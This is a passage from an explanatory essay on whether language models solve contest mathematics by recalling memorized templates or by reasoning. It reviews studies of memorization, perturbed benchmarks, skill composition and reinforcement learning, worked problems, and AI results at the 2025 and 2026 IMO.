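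The finding rules out both a stored table of answers and a perfect algorithm. Few people on either side hold those extreme views, so both sides can cite it as support. Predicting how a model will do on new problems depends on how widely its rules apply. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that the largest Minerva model got over 80% of ten-digit additions right. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so it can't have stored the answers. On 18-digit additions it got over 20%. If it were equally reliable on every digit, 80% on ten digits would imply about 67% on eighteen, so its method seems to get less reliable as the numbers get longer. This is roughly how one would expect a patchwork of rules to fail, though Minerva may not add the way Llama does.

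The rules a model learns carry over between different ways of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that a small set of neurons handles the same calculation whether it is written in symbols, as a word problem or in computer code. When a model failed in one format, copying the activity of those neurons from another format corrected most of the errors. In those cases, the model had the right rules but hadn't activated them properly.

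This research covers arithmetic problems that a model answers in a single step, not the long written working of a reasoning model. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might calculate differently. A contestant who remembers that 7 × 8 = 56 can still find an original proof, so we can infer little about how a model chooses the next step of an argument from evidence that its arithmetic relies on narrow rules.

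### Separating memory from reasoning inside a model

Some researchers have tried to remove a model's memorized text and see what else goes with it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split parts of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model into components. They ranked these by how much a small change to each would affect the model's predictions, averaged over a large sample of text. Components that many texts use rank high. Those that only a few texts use rank low, because their effects mostly wash out in the average. Deleting the low-ranked components in three layers had very different effects on different tasks:

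| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Mathematics came closer to recitation than logical reasoning did, but this gives the sceptics only limited support, because the mathematics tests relied heavily on arithmetic and some of the errors were in the arithmetic alone. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original, reached 20 + 80 + 160 and gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized such sums or needed rarely used components to calculate precisely. Some other pairs of solutions matched less closely, so the sheep problem shows that a model can still plan a solution correctly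 when its arithmetic fails, but not how often this happens.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activity just before it answers, once over questions that call for reasoning and once over questions that call for memory, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question in four families of models, across subjects and languages. Pushing the activity along this direction improved answers to reasoning questions, and pushing it the opposite way improved answers to memory questions.

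The separation was gradual. Programming tasks, which seem to need both abilities, fell near the middle, and in one model a question's position correlated at 0.84 with how much reasoning GPT-4o judged it to need. These results fit a scale from recall to technique better than a sharp division. But the direction distinguishes kinds of question, and Hong and colleagues put every GSM8K problem in the reasoning group, so a problem the model had memorized would still be labeled "reasoning". The method therefore can't yet show whether a model recalled a particular correct answer.

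Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, come closer to identifying recall of particular answers. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models that improved even when the rewards were random or wrong. On MATH-500, a set of problems from the same collection that Minerva's developers used, this training made the correct answers more predictable to the model but the text as a whole less predictable. That pattern is easier to explain if the training brings out answers the model had already stored than if it teaches the model to reason. The pattern didn't appear on LiveMathBench, a set chosen because it hadn't leaked, or in a Llama model.

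Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see where the improvement came from. Copying restored many correct answers up to layer 20 and far fewer from layer 21, and they conclude that the model retrieves the stored answer in layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's performance on the leaked problems by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which could wrongly include some problems it had learned to solve without memorizing the answer. The contrast with LiveMathBench makes this less of a concern.

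Lewkowycz and colleagues found little sign of memorization on MATH in 2022, and Yan and colleagues found a good deal of it on problems from the same collection four years later. The two studies tested different models with different training data, so their results don't conflict. A benchmark can measure technique in one model and recall in another, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. With an open model, they can examine the model's internals and estimate how much of a score comes from leaked answers. Outsiders can't do that for the commercial systems that won the IMO medals, so they have to rely on new problems and altered versions of old ones.

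## Evidence from problems where the familiar method fails

Sceptics and defenders of the parity argument disagree about how often a model will detect that a familiar method no longer works. Simple perturbations can't resolve this disagreement, so researchers have also written hard ones.

### Small changes that break the method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH: a simple perturbation, which usually just changes the numbers, and a hard perturbation, for which the original method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote them, changing as few words as they could and making sure that both new answers differed from the original. A text-similarity measure matched nearly every hard version to its original, so a solver that relies on wording would be drawn to the old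 method.

In one of the originals, ten people sit at a round table, and someone picks three of them at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three are in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of those choices are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The three must again be in a row, but now with the second presenter in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices of presenters. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present first and third in either order, so 20 choices work and the probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

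Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated both conditions correctly, concluded that all three people must sit consecutively, and answered 1/12. That conclusion is true but omits who must sit in the middle. In 20 repeated trials, the model answered correctly half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind, so it could make this distinction, but not reliably.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models and didn't let them run code, because a brute-force program could solve many of the problems. They also ran a variant in which each model first read the original problem and its solution. These are the scores of five of the models, in percent:

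| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Simple version, original solution shown | Hard version, original solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 94.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 77.1 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 83.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 36.6 | 10.8 |

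All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. Most did only slightly worse, or no worse, on the simple versions, as we would expect if they were using templates or techniques rather than recalling solutions to specific problems.

MetaMath-13B, an older and weaker model, gives an example of specific recall. MATH has a training half, which developers may use, and a test half. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the originals from the training half but only 5.2% from the test half. On simple versions of the training-half problems, in which the annotators changed the numbers, it scored 7.3%, so nearly all its advantage vanished. o1-mini had no such advantage on the training half.

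### How much of the drop comes from misapplied methods

The hard versions are harder by design. Huang and colleagues asked annotators for changes that require deeper understanding, and a common way to make them was to raise the degree of a polynomial or to make a number too large for brute force. A model that never misapplied a template would still lose marks on such problems. Let $S$ be a model's score on the simple versions, $H$ its score on the hard ones, and $E$ the score it would get on problems as difficult as the hard versions but unlike any well-known problem. Then

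$$S-H=(S-E)+(E-H).$$

The first bracket is the drop due to extra difficulty, and the second is the drop due to looking familiar. For o1-mini they total 16.5 points, but separating them requires measuring $E$, and the benchmark has no problems that would allow this.

Luchins's last water-jar puzzle avoids this problem because it needs an easier method than the one people had been practising, so its difficulty can't explain why they get stuck. A benchmark of hard perturbations that are no harder to solve than the originals would be more informative than one in which all the problems also get harder. The question about integers divisible by 4 or 6 comes close, since taking a least common multiple is hardly more work than multiplying.

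Huang and colleagues estimated the second bracket differently, by reading wrong answers. They attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to what they call memorization, in which the model ignores a changed condition or uses the old technique without checking that it still fits. Each percentage is based on 20 errors read by hand, so it is compatible with a wide range of true shares, from about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and about 11% to 47% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

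Taken at face value, the 40% would explain about half of o1-mini's 16.5-point drop. The model got 60 hard versions wrong, and 40% of those is 24 problems, or 8.6 points. With sampling error, the range is about 5 to 13 points. This estimate assumes that o1-mini would have solved those problems if it had checked the conditions, but Huang and colleagues say that failing to check them often occurred alongside other mistakes.

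They expect memorization to become the next bottleneck because it makes up a larger share of stronger models' errors. But it accounts for a quarter of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171 errors, or about 43 problems, compared with 24 problems for o1-mini, the stronger model. If these estimates are roughly right, o1-mini misapplied methods less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the share is larger only because o1-mini made proportionally even fewer mistakes of other kinds.

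Some of the errors are also hard to classify. One original asks for all integers $n$ with $\lfloor n^2/4\rfloor-\lfloor n/2\rfloor^2=2$, and the only one is 5. The hard version is

$$\lfloor n^2/9\rfloor-\lfloor n/3\rfloor^2=2,$$

and asks only for the smallest such integer, which is 10. In one run o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both work and then gave both as its answer. It made this mistake in a quarter of 20 repeated trials and got the rest right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized what the original asks for. That may be so, but it did the new mathematics correctly, and a solver that had never seen the original might also list every solution out of habit.

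The models weren't reciting old solutions. For 15 of the 18 models, less than 10% of the errors on hard versions matched the original problem's answer. For the other three, including o1-mini, the share was 14% to 16%. The researchers read the responses with matching answers and found only one in which the model had written the same text for both problems.

The study also has no human baseline. A good contestant would probably lose marks on the hard versions too, but without human scores we can't say whether o1-mini misses changed conditions more often than a person who scores 94% on the originals. Every model in the study dates from 2024 or earlier, before any language model had won an IMO gold medal, so the results are better evidence of the kind of error models make than of how often current systems make it.

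### When the old solution is in view

Showing a model the original solution makes the familiar template as easy to find as possible. This usually helped a great deal on the simple versions, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58% to 83%. On the hard versions, most models gained less than 5 points, because the example helped with some problems and hurt with others. o1-mini's score didn't change, because it solved 24 problems it had previously got wrong and failed on 24 it had previously got right.

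Huang and colleagues think the new failures occurred because the example misled the model, but some must be due to chance. o1-mini solved the problem with $\lfloor n^2/9\rfloor$ in three out of four trials. At that rate, it has a 0.75 × 0.25 = 19% chance of solving it on one attempt and failing on the next, even if the example has no effect. A second run without the example would show how many of the 24 failures to expect by chance.

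A comparison with unrelated examples is more favourable to the models. Huang and colleagues also showed each model a random problem from the same category, with its solution. With one exception, every model did better on the hard versions after seeing the original problem and solution than after seeing the random one (49.5% compared with 40.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 78.5% compared with 76.0% for o1-mini). Since the original solution doesn't work unchanged on the hard versions, this is some evidence that models can adapt a method that doesn't quite fit. For the middle view, that ability matters as much as noticing that the method doesn't fit.

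### Three kinds of novelty

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity works out what an existing style or set of rules allows, and transformational creativity changes the rules to allow ideas that were impossible before. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, turned each kind into a test of what a model can do after practising something simpler.

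They wrote 40 programs that generate problems and used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems at a time. They then tested the model on problems that differed from the training set in one of the three ways. Their own examples show the differences:

| Kind | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon form | The same for a regular dodecagon |
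| Combinational | Find the highest common factor of two integers; separately, find the real roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformational | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the words of length $n$ that can be made from $n-1$ copies each of three letters |

Reinforcement learning helped most with larger problems of the same type. On logic puzzles, the model started at 30% and gained 61 points on problems of the size it had practised and 53 on larger ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points on the practised sizes but only 8 on larger ones. On highest-common-factor problems, practising the four easiest levels did not raise the model's score on the fifth, where it solved only 3%.

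It gained much less on combined skills. Practice raised its accuracy on one skill, rotating polygons, by nearly 70 points from 13%, but on problems that needed two practised skills together it usually improved by a few points or not at all. It didn't improve on problems that combine common factors with polynomial roots, such as finding the greatest common divisor of these two polynomials:

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1),\qquad x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4).$$

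The answer is $x^2+1$. Comparing real roots, as the practice on cubics might suggest, doesn't work. The first polynomial's only real root is 1 and the second's are 2 and −2, so a solver who compares only those will conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. The practice on integers is more useful, but only if the solver sees that repeated division with remainder also works for polynomials.

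Gains were larger for two pairs of skills, at 7.5 and 15 points on the combined problems. When the researchers replaced either skill in a pair with a related one, the gain shrank. They conclude that reinforcement learning can help a model combine two skills if they are closely related and the model has practised both enough.

On problems that need a new tactic, the model's accuracy stayed at or near zero in most of the settings. The largest gain was 10 points, which came from easy variants on which the old tactic still worked. In one setting, finding the rank of a matrix, the untrained model already solved 70% of the test problems. Practice with the familiar tactic raised its score by 56 points on practice-type problems but lowered it by 30 points on the test problems. This resembles Qwen's drop on pigeonhole problems after practice on complement reasoning.

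### A new tactic that is three centuries old

Sun, Hu and colleagues call a tactic new if the practice problems don't teach it, so it may already be familiar in mathematics, or even to the model. In the word-counting example, the practised tactic is to take cases by the number of c's. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. For the test problem, it is quicker to count all $3^n$ length-$n$ strings over three letters and subtract the 3 that repeat a single letter, which gives $3^n-3$. This is complement reasoning, which olympiad books teach as a basic technique.

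One of their algebra problems is more striking:

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0.$$

The practised tactic is to list every fraction that could be a root and try each one. Here the only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4. But the left side is −4 at $x=0$ and 27 at $x=1$, and it increases everywhere, so the only real root lies between 0 and 1 and none of the candidates works. The tactic that does work is to substitute

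$$x=t-\frac{2}{t}.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$x^5=t^5-10t^3+40t-\frac{80}{t}+\frac{80}{t^3}-\frac{32}{t^5},$$

$$10x^3=10t^3-60t+\frac{120}{t}-\frac{80}{t^3},\qquad 20x=20t-\frac{40}{t}.$$

When we add these up, everything cancels except the first and last terms of $x^5$, and the equation becomes

$$t^5-\frac{32}{t^5}=4.$$

Writing $s$ for $t^5$ and multiplying by $s$ gives $s^2-4s-32=0$, or $(s-8)(s+4)=0$. If $s=8$, then $t=\sqrt[5]{8}$ and $2/t=\sqrt[5]{4}$, so

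$$x=\sqrt[5]{8}-\sqrt[5]{4}\approx 0.196.$$

The other solution, $s=-4$, gives the same $x$. (The hint printed with the problem mentions a quadratic in $t^2$, but the working gives one in $t^5$.)

Nobody would think of this substitution by extending the search for fractions, so it does seem to need a leap. But Abraham de Moivre solved equations of this form in the early eighteenth century. The substitution $x=t-a/t$ works on any equation of the form

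$$x^5+5ax^3+5a^2x+b=0,$$

and the example has $a=2$ and $b=-4$. That is a solution template with two slots. It also comes with a condition, which is that the coefficient of $x$ must be one-fifth of the square of the coefficient of $x^3$. If we change 20 to 21, the terms no longer cancel and the trick fails, so a solver who knows the template can still fall for a hard perturbation of it.

Whether the quintic calls for transformational creativity therefore depends on what the solver already knows. Boden allowed for this by separating ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and Lithner requires only that creative reasoning be new to the student. OMEGA tests novelty relative to a short course of practice. A model that fails to use de Moivre's trick gets the same score whether or not the trick appeared in its pretraining data.

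Sun, Hu and colleagues accept that extra training data could probably fix many of the failures they found, but they think such fixes could hide a deeper weakness. Defenders of the parity argument can answer that contestants fix their own weaknesses in the same way. The sceptic's best reply is that no stock of tricks is complete, so it still matters what a solver does when none of its tricks work. OMEGA is evidence that a small model, after narrow training, does very little in that situation. It provides less evidence about large models with broader training, and none about people. The paper contrasts its results with the way mathematicians combine their skills, but its example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which is not typical of human problem-solving.

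### Whether models can learn to combine skills

Later experiments mostly confirm that practising skills separately isn't enough. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had to combine facts from memory with facts in the question. When fine-tuned on each skill alone, it did far worse than a version fine-tuned on the combined task. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practised either single operations, such as one change to a short list of numbers, or sequences of operations. Practising single operations didn't reliably improve accuracy on sequences. Practising sequences improved it a great deal, while accuracy on single operations mostly held steady or improved.

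A model can learn to combine skills if its training includes combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, used the pairs for reinforcement learning, and tested the models on chains of three problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs got 69.4% right, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

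These chains are less demanding than OMEGA's combined problems. A model can solve a chain one problem at a time, using each answer in the next, whereas Sun, Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a solver could do by applying one skill after the other. Greater reliability on each problem could also explain much of the gain. If all three parts of a chain must be right and the parts are independent, 40.3% corresponds to about 74% per part and 69.4% to about 89%. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, warn more generally that studies often confuse combining skills with coping with longer problems. They used Countdown, a game of reaching a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers, because the structure of each solution shows which parts the model reused.

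Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim on the other side from OMEGA in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, concluding that models acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing ones they already have. They used an artificial task, predicting what a function does to a string of letters, to keep leaked problems from affecting the result. The claim is narrow, because applying one known function to the output of another is the simplest kind of combination. Still, a system that can do it reliably can solve many more problems than it has stored.

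Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model needs to see combinations of skills before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could already solve two kinds of algebra problem practised, through reinforcement learning, on chains of three to five of them. They improved on these longer chains only if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, even though they could solve each kind of problem separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with what Yuan and colleagues found. The results may differ because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that sometimes succeed. A model that almost never completes a chain gets almost no reward to learn from, and how often it completes one by luck varies between tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also supports training first on worked examples that contain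 combinations, then using reinforcement learning on new combinations.

Combining steps learned elsewhere can also help with hard mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained further on puzzles, with no added mathematics problems. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of olympiad-style problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 16% to 36%. Fine-tuning on puzzles contributed 7 points and ordinary reinforcement learning 6. But the reinforcement learning also made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or backtrack, which a solver needs to do when the first method fails. Adding a reward for unusual correct solutions restored this behaviour and gained another 7 points. The model had already learned mathematics in its general training, so the puzzles may have helped it use what it knew rather than taught it any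 new mathematics.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on OMEGA, asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model methods it lacked. They built families of programming problems to test this, including some that the *DELTA* abstract describes as unsolved by the untrained model even after many attempts. They conclude that reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely". This is more optimistic than OMEGA, but it concerns programming rather than mathematics.

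### New methods or a new choice among old ones

A model that starts using a different method after training may have learned it during training, or may have already known it but rarely used it. To distinguish these possibilities, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from each version and sorted them by the main idea of the solution, ignoring notation and arithmetic.

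After training, the model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its responses used a method that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 original responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a faster search. The later methods may not have been new to the model, because a sample of 16 has a 44% chance of missing a method that the original version would use in 5% of its responses.

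Cheng and colleagues also worked out what would happen if reinforcement learning changed only the choice of method. In an idealised limit, the trained model keeps only the methods that its training problems most support, and chooses among them in the same proportions as before. Let $F$ be the set of methods that training favours for a new problem, $V$ the set that actually work on it, and $\pi_0$ the original model's probability of choosing a method from a set. After training, the probability of choosing a method that works is

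$$\frac{\pi_0(F\cap V)}{\pi_0(F)}.$$

Suppose the original model tries method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only C works. If training eliminates A and keeps the ratio of B to C the same, the chance of choosing C rises from 10% to 0.1/0.4 = 25%. If training eliminates C instead, the chance falls to zero. In either case, the model hasn't learned or forgotten how to carry out any method, but its success rate changes. This could explain the matrix-rank result in OMEGA, where the model got better at the practised problems and worse at those that needed a different approach, although Sun, Hu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

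On this account, reinforcement learning on familiar problems risks harming performance specifically on problems where the familiar method fails. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this. In mathematics especially, training usually raised the share of problems solved on a single try but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 tries, as one would expect if some rare methods had become even rarer. But on BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single try and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 tries.

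### Finding a method and carrying it out

A solver can also choose the right method and get a wrong answer because it doesn't finish applying it. The standard way to find the rank of a matrix is a long but mostly mechanical series of row operations. Sun, Hu and colleagues found that in DeepSeek R1's wrong answers to such problems, calculation made up about 65% of the written working for the smallest matrices and less than 40% for the largest, with guesses about the answer taking up more of the rest. Its calculations were, if anything, more accurate on the larger matrices, so R1 seems to have been able to use the method but stopped applying it.

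Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, measured the two abilities separately in four models from 2026. Their 57 problems include 35 from olympiads and selection tests held that year, with no geometry. For each problem, they wrote a sketch of a working strategy in at most 25 words. A model that receives the sketch no longer has to find a method, so its success rate shows how well it can turn one into a full proof. If $\alpha$ is the chance of finding a workable strategy within a fixed budget and $\varepsilon$ the chance of completing it, then the chance of solving the problem unaided is

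$$q=\alpha\,\varepsilon.$$

They also gave models a sketch from a different problem in the same field, to check that any benefit came from the sketch's content. Each model attempted each of the 35 new problems three times under each condition. The last column is the first divided by the third, which is a rough estimate of $\alpha$.

| Model | No sketch, solved of 105 | Another problem's sketch | Correct sketch | Estimated chance of finding a method |
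|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 77 | 104 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 | 41 | 73 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 38 | 81 | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24 | 13 | 48 | 50% |

GPT-5.5 proved almost everything when given a correct sketch, so nearly all its failures came from not finding a method. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 had similar scores unaided, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4 found a method less often but was better at completing one, so a hint would help it more. Opus often needed more time to finish. Across all 57 problems, it completed 113 of 171 proofs from a sketch within the basic budget and 153 with eight times that budget.

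Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the proofs, and a panel of IMO medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of the 50 they checked. A bigger concern is that a 25-word sketch can reveal the construction on which the whole proof depends, as well as naming a technique. Finding that construction may be most of the difficulty. The estimates of $\alpha$ then describe the chance of finding the key idea, which is more than choosing from a list of known techniques. The estimates also don't show how a model found its method when it succeeded, so a sceptic can say that GPT-5.5 had a matching template for four problems in five.

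The sketches from other problems test whether current models check that a method applies. Three of the four models lost only a few points, a difference that could easily be chance, so they mostly ignored the inapplicable advice or recovered from it. The fourth, Muse Spark 1.2, solved barely half as many problems as it did with no sketch. But a plan for a different problem is much easier to reject than a method that nearly fits, so the other three might still have trouble with the round-table question.

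Hasan and colleagues also ran something close to a test of fixation. When attempts on the 35 new problems had still failed after three times the basic budget, they gave the model the correct sketch and compared the results with those of the same model given the sketch at the start. If a model were stuck on its first idea, the late sketch should have helped less. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 either way, Opus 20 of 48 either way, and GPT-5.4 29 of 45 with the late sketch and 30 with the early one. Only Muse Spark 1.2 seemed to be held back by its earlier work, solving 17 of 71 with the late sketch and 34 with the early one. The comparison with people is loose, because nobody told the better move to the chess experts who kept looking at the squares of the familiar win. But three of the four models could drop a failed approach once they were given a better one, and their difficulty was in finding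 it.

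## What contest scores can predict about research mathematics

Imagine two AI systems, X and Y. X solves 90% of the problems that its templates cover and 20% of the rest, while Y solves 83% of both kinds. If X's templates cover 90% of a contest, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%, the same as Y's. If they cover only 30% of the problems in a research area, X's expected score falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%, while Y's stays at 83%.

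Like the imaginary solvers who tied at 80%, X and Y have the same contest score but very different prospects. A longer contest of the same kind wouldn't separate them, because both would average 83% over a thousand problems. A second test with a different template coverage would. Let $a$ be the share of covered problems that a system solves and $b$ the share of the others. If its scores are $S_1$ and $S_2$ on tests with coverage $c_1$ and $c_2$, then

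$$a-b=\frac{S_1-S_2}{c_1-c_2}.$$

For X this gives 0.42/0.6 = 0.7, the gap between its 90% and its 20%. For Y it gives zero.

Outsiders rarely know the coverage, but they can judge which problems needed more than a familiar method. Y is about four times as likely as X to solve a problem outside the templates, whereas their chances are nearly equal on a covered problem. But an IMO has only six problems, so at 90% coverage the templates would cover every problem in about 53% of contests (0.9⁶).

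### One hard problem in 2025

At the 2025 IMO, the gold-medal systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth, each scoring 35 out of 42. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued that these results showed little about how far the systems' abilities had advanced. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

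| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | Burnham's account of the AI solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra in place of one geometric insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved by the route people take |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved by the route people take |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved by the route people take |
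| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved, and the final answer was wrong |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. This one had five problems rated 25 or below, which has happened at only one other IMO since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal" and that only two other problems have reached in that time. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 USAMO, and AlphaProof, Google's earlier mathematics-only system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. So the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, and the sixth was much harder than any they had done.

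Burnham also read the proofs, and found that the five easier problems mostly gave way to doing the obvious thing. Problem 3 is about functions $f$ from positive integers to positive integers such that, for all $a$ and $b$,

$$f(a)\ \text{divides}\ b^a-f(b)^{f(a)}.$$

The task is to find the smallest $c$ for which $f(n)\le cn$ always holds. An early step shows that either $f(n)=n$ for every $n$, or $f(r)=1$ for every odd prime $r$. In the second case, suppose an odd prime $r$ divides some $f(n)$. Putting $a=n$ and $b=r$ into the condition shows that $f(n)$, and therefore $r$, divides $r^n-1$. But $r$ also divides $r^n$, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. Every value of $f$ is therefore a power of 2, and two more steps give the answer, $c=4$. A solver would naturally try primes because the condition holds for all $a$ and $b$, and OpenAI's proof uses them.

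In problem 6, the solver must find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112, and no language model found it.

We would expect X to solve the five problems with obvious approaches and fail on problem 6, which had none. But when we compared X and Y, we assumed that uncovered problems are no harder than covered ones, and problem 6 was so hard that a system like Y would probably have missed it too. A problem rated 35 or 40 that needed an original idea would have been a better test.

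### What the gold medals did show

Burnham's forecast before the contest, also for Epoch AI, gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution. Models then solved problem 3. He had picked those two problems because the last problem of each day is normally the hardest, but in 2025 problem 3 wasn't especially hard. He had also warned in the forecast that medals were a fickle measure and that someone would have to read the solutions, so it would be unfair to call his later argument an excuse. Still, he had thought the best language model would most likely solve three problems, and two models solved five.

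He accepts that the systems had become more reliable. Each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Models already on the market did far worse on the same problems, scoring below 40% according to Balunović and colleagues. Accounts differ on whether any of them fully solved a problem. Burnham says Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in one of four attempts, while the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American that none of the five models tested produced a completely correct solution. Research needs reliable proofs, so this improvement matters for prediction even if it involved no new kind of idea.

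Riehl also objected that AI systems often generate many solutions, grade them and submit the best, as if several students had worked separately and then pooled their efforts. That makes the comparison with one contestant unfair. The objection matters less for predicting research, where a system can discard any number of drafts as long as it can pick out the good one itself.

OpenAI's Alexander Wei had made a more ambitious case when he announced the result, in a post that *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces. He measured progress by how long top human solvers need for a typical problem, which he put at about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 for MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. He also stressed that the proofs were hard to verify and that OpenAI had used general-purpose training methods. He later told Scientific American that the company hoped the methods would work outside mathematics.

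If the methods really were general, the score is less likely to come from a narrow stock of olympiad templates. But the time a person needs for a problem is only a rough guide to what a model has to do to solve it. Problem 2 was a long calculation, which a model can do without choosing between many methods. On Wei's scale, a working year of about 2,000 hours is also roughly a thousand times as long as an IMO problem takes.

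Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, examined the public version of Google's gold-medal model. It found that the model could be a helpful research assistant and used background knowledge better than before, but showed limited creativity.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), said that their systems had scored 42 out of 42 at that year's IMO. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. By its own account, Xiaohongshu received the problems only after the contestants sat the exam, allowed no human intervention, and submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. The investor Deedy Das said that four leading models also scored 42 when he gave them the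 problems, but this was a private, unofficial test.

Official graders can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how it was produced. The IMO graded Google DeepMind's proofs in 2025, but its president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote plans to release its model openly, which would let researchers repeat the test and examine the model's internals.

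The 2026 IMO exam seems to have been harder for people than the 2025 one. The New Zealand Mathematical Olympiad Committee's *2026 IMO Results* (2026) lists a silver medal for 25 points, which earned only bronze in 2025 (International Mathematical Olympiad, *Team Score Distribution*). In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), the software company Cline puts the gold cut-off at 29, down from 35.

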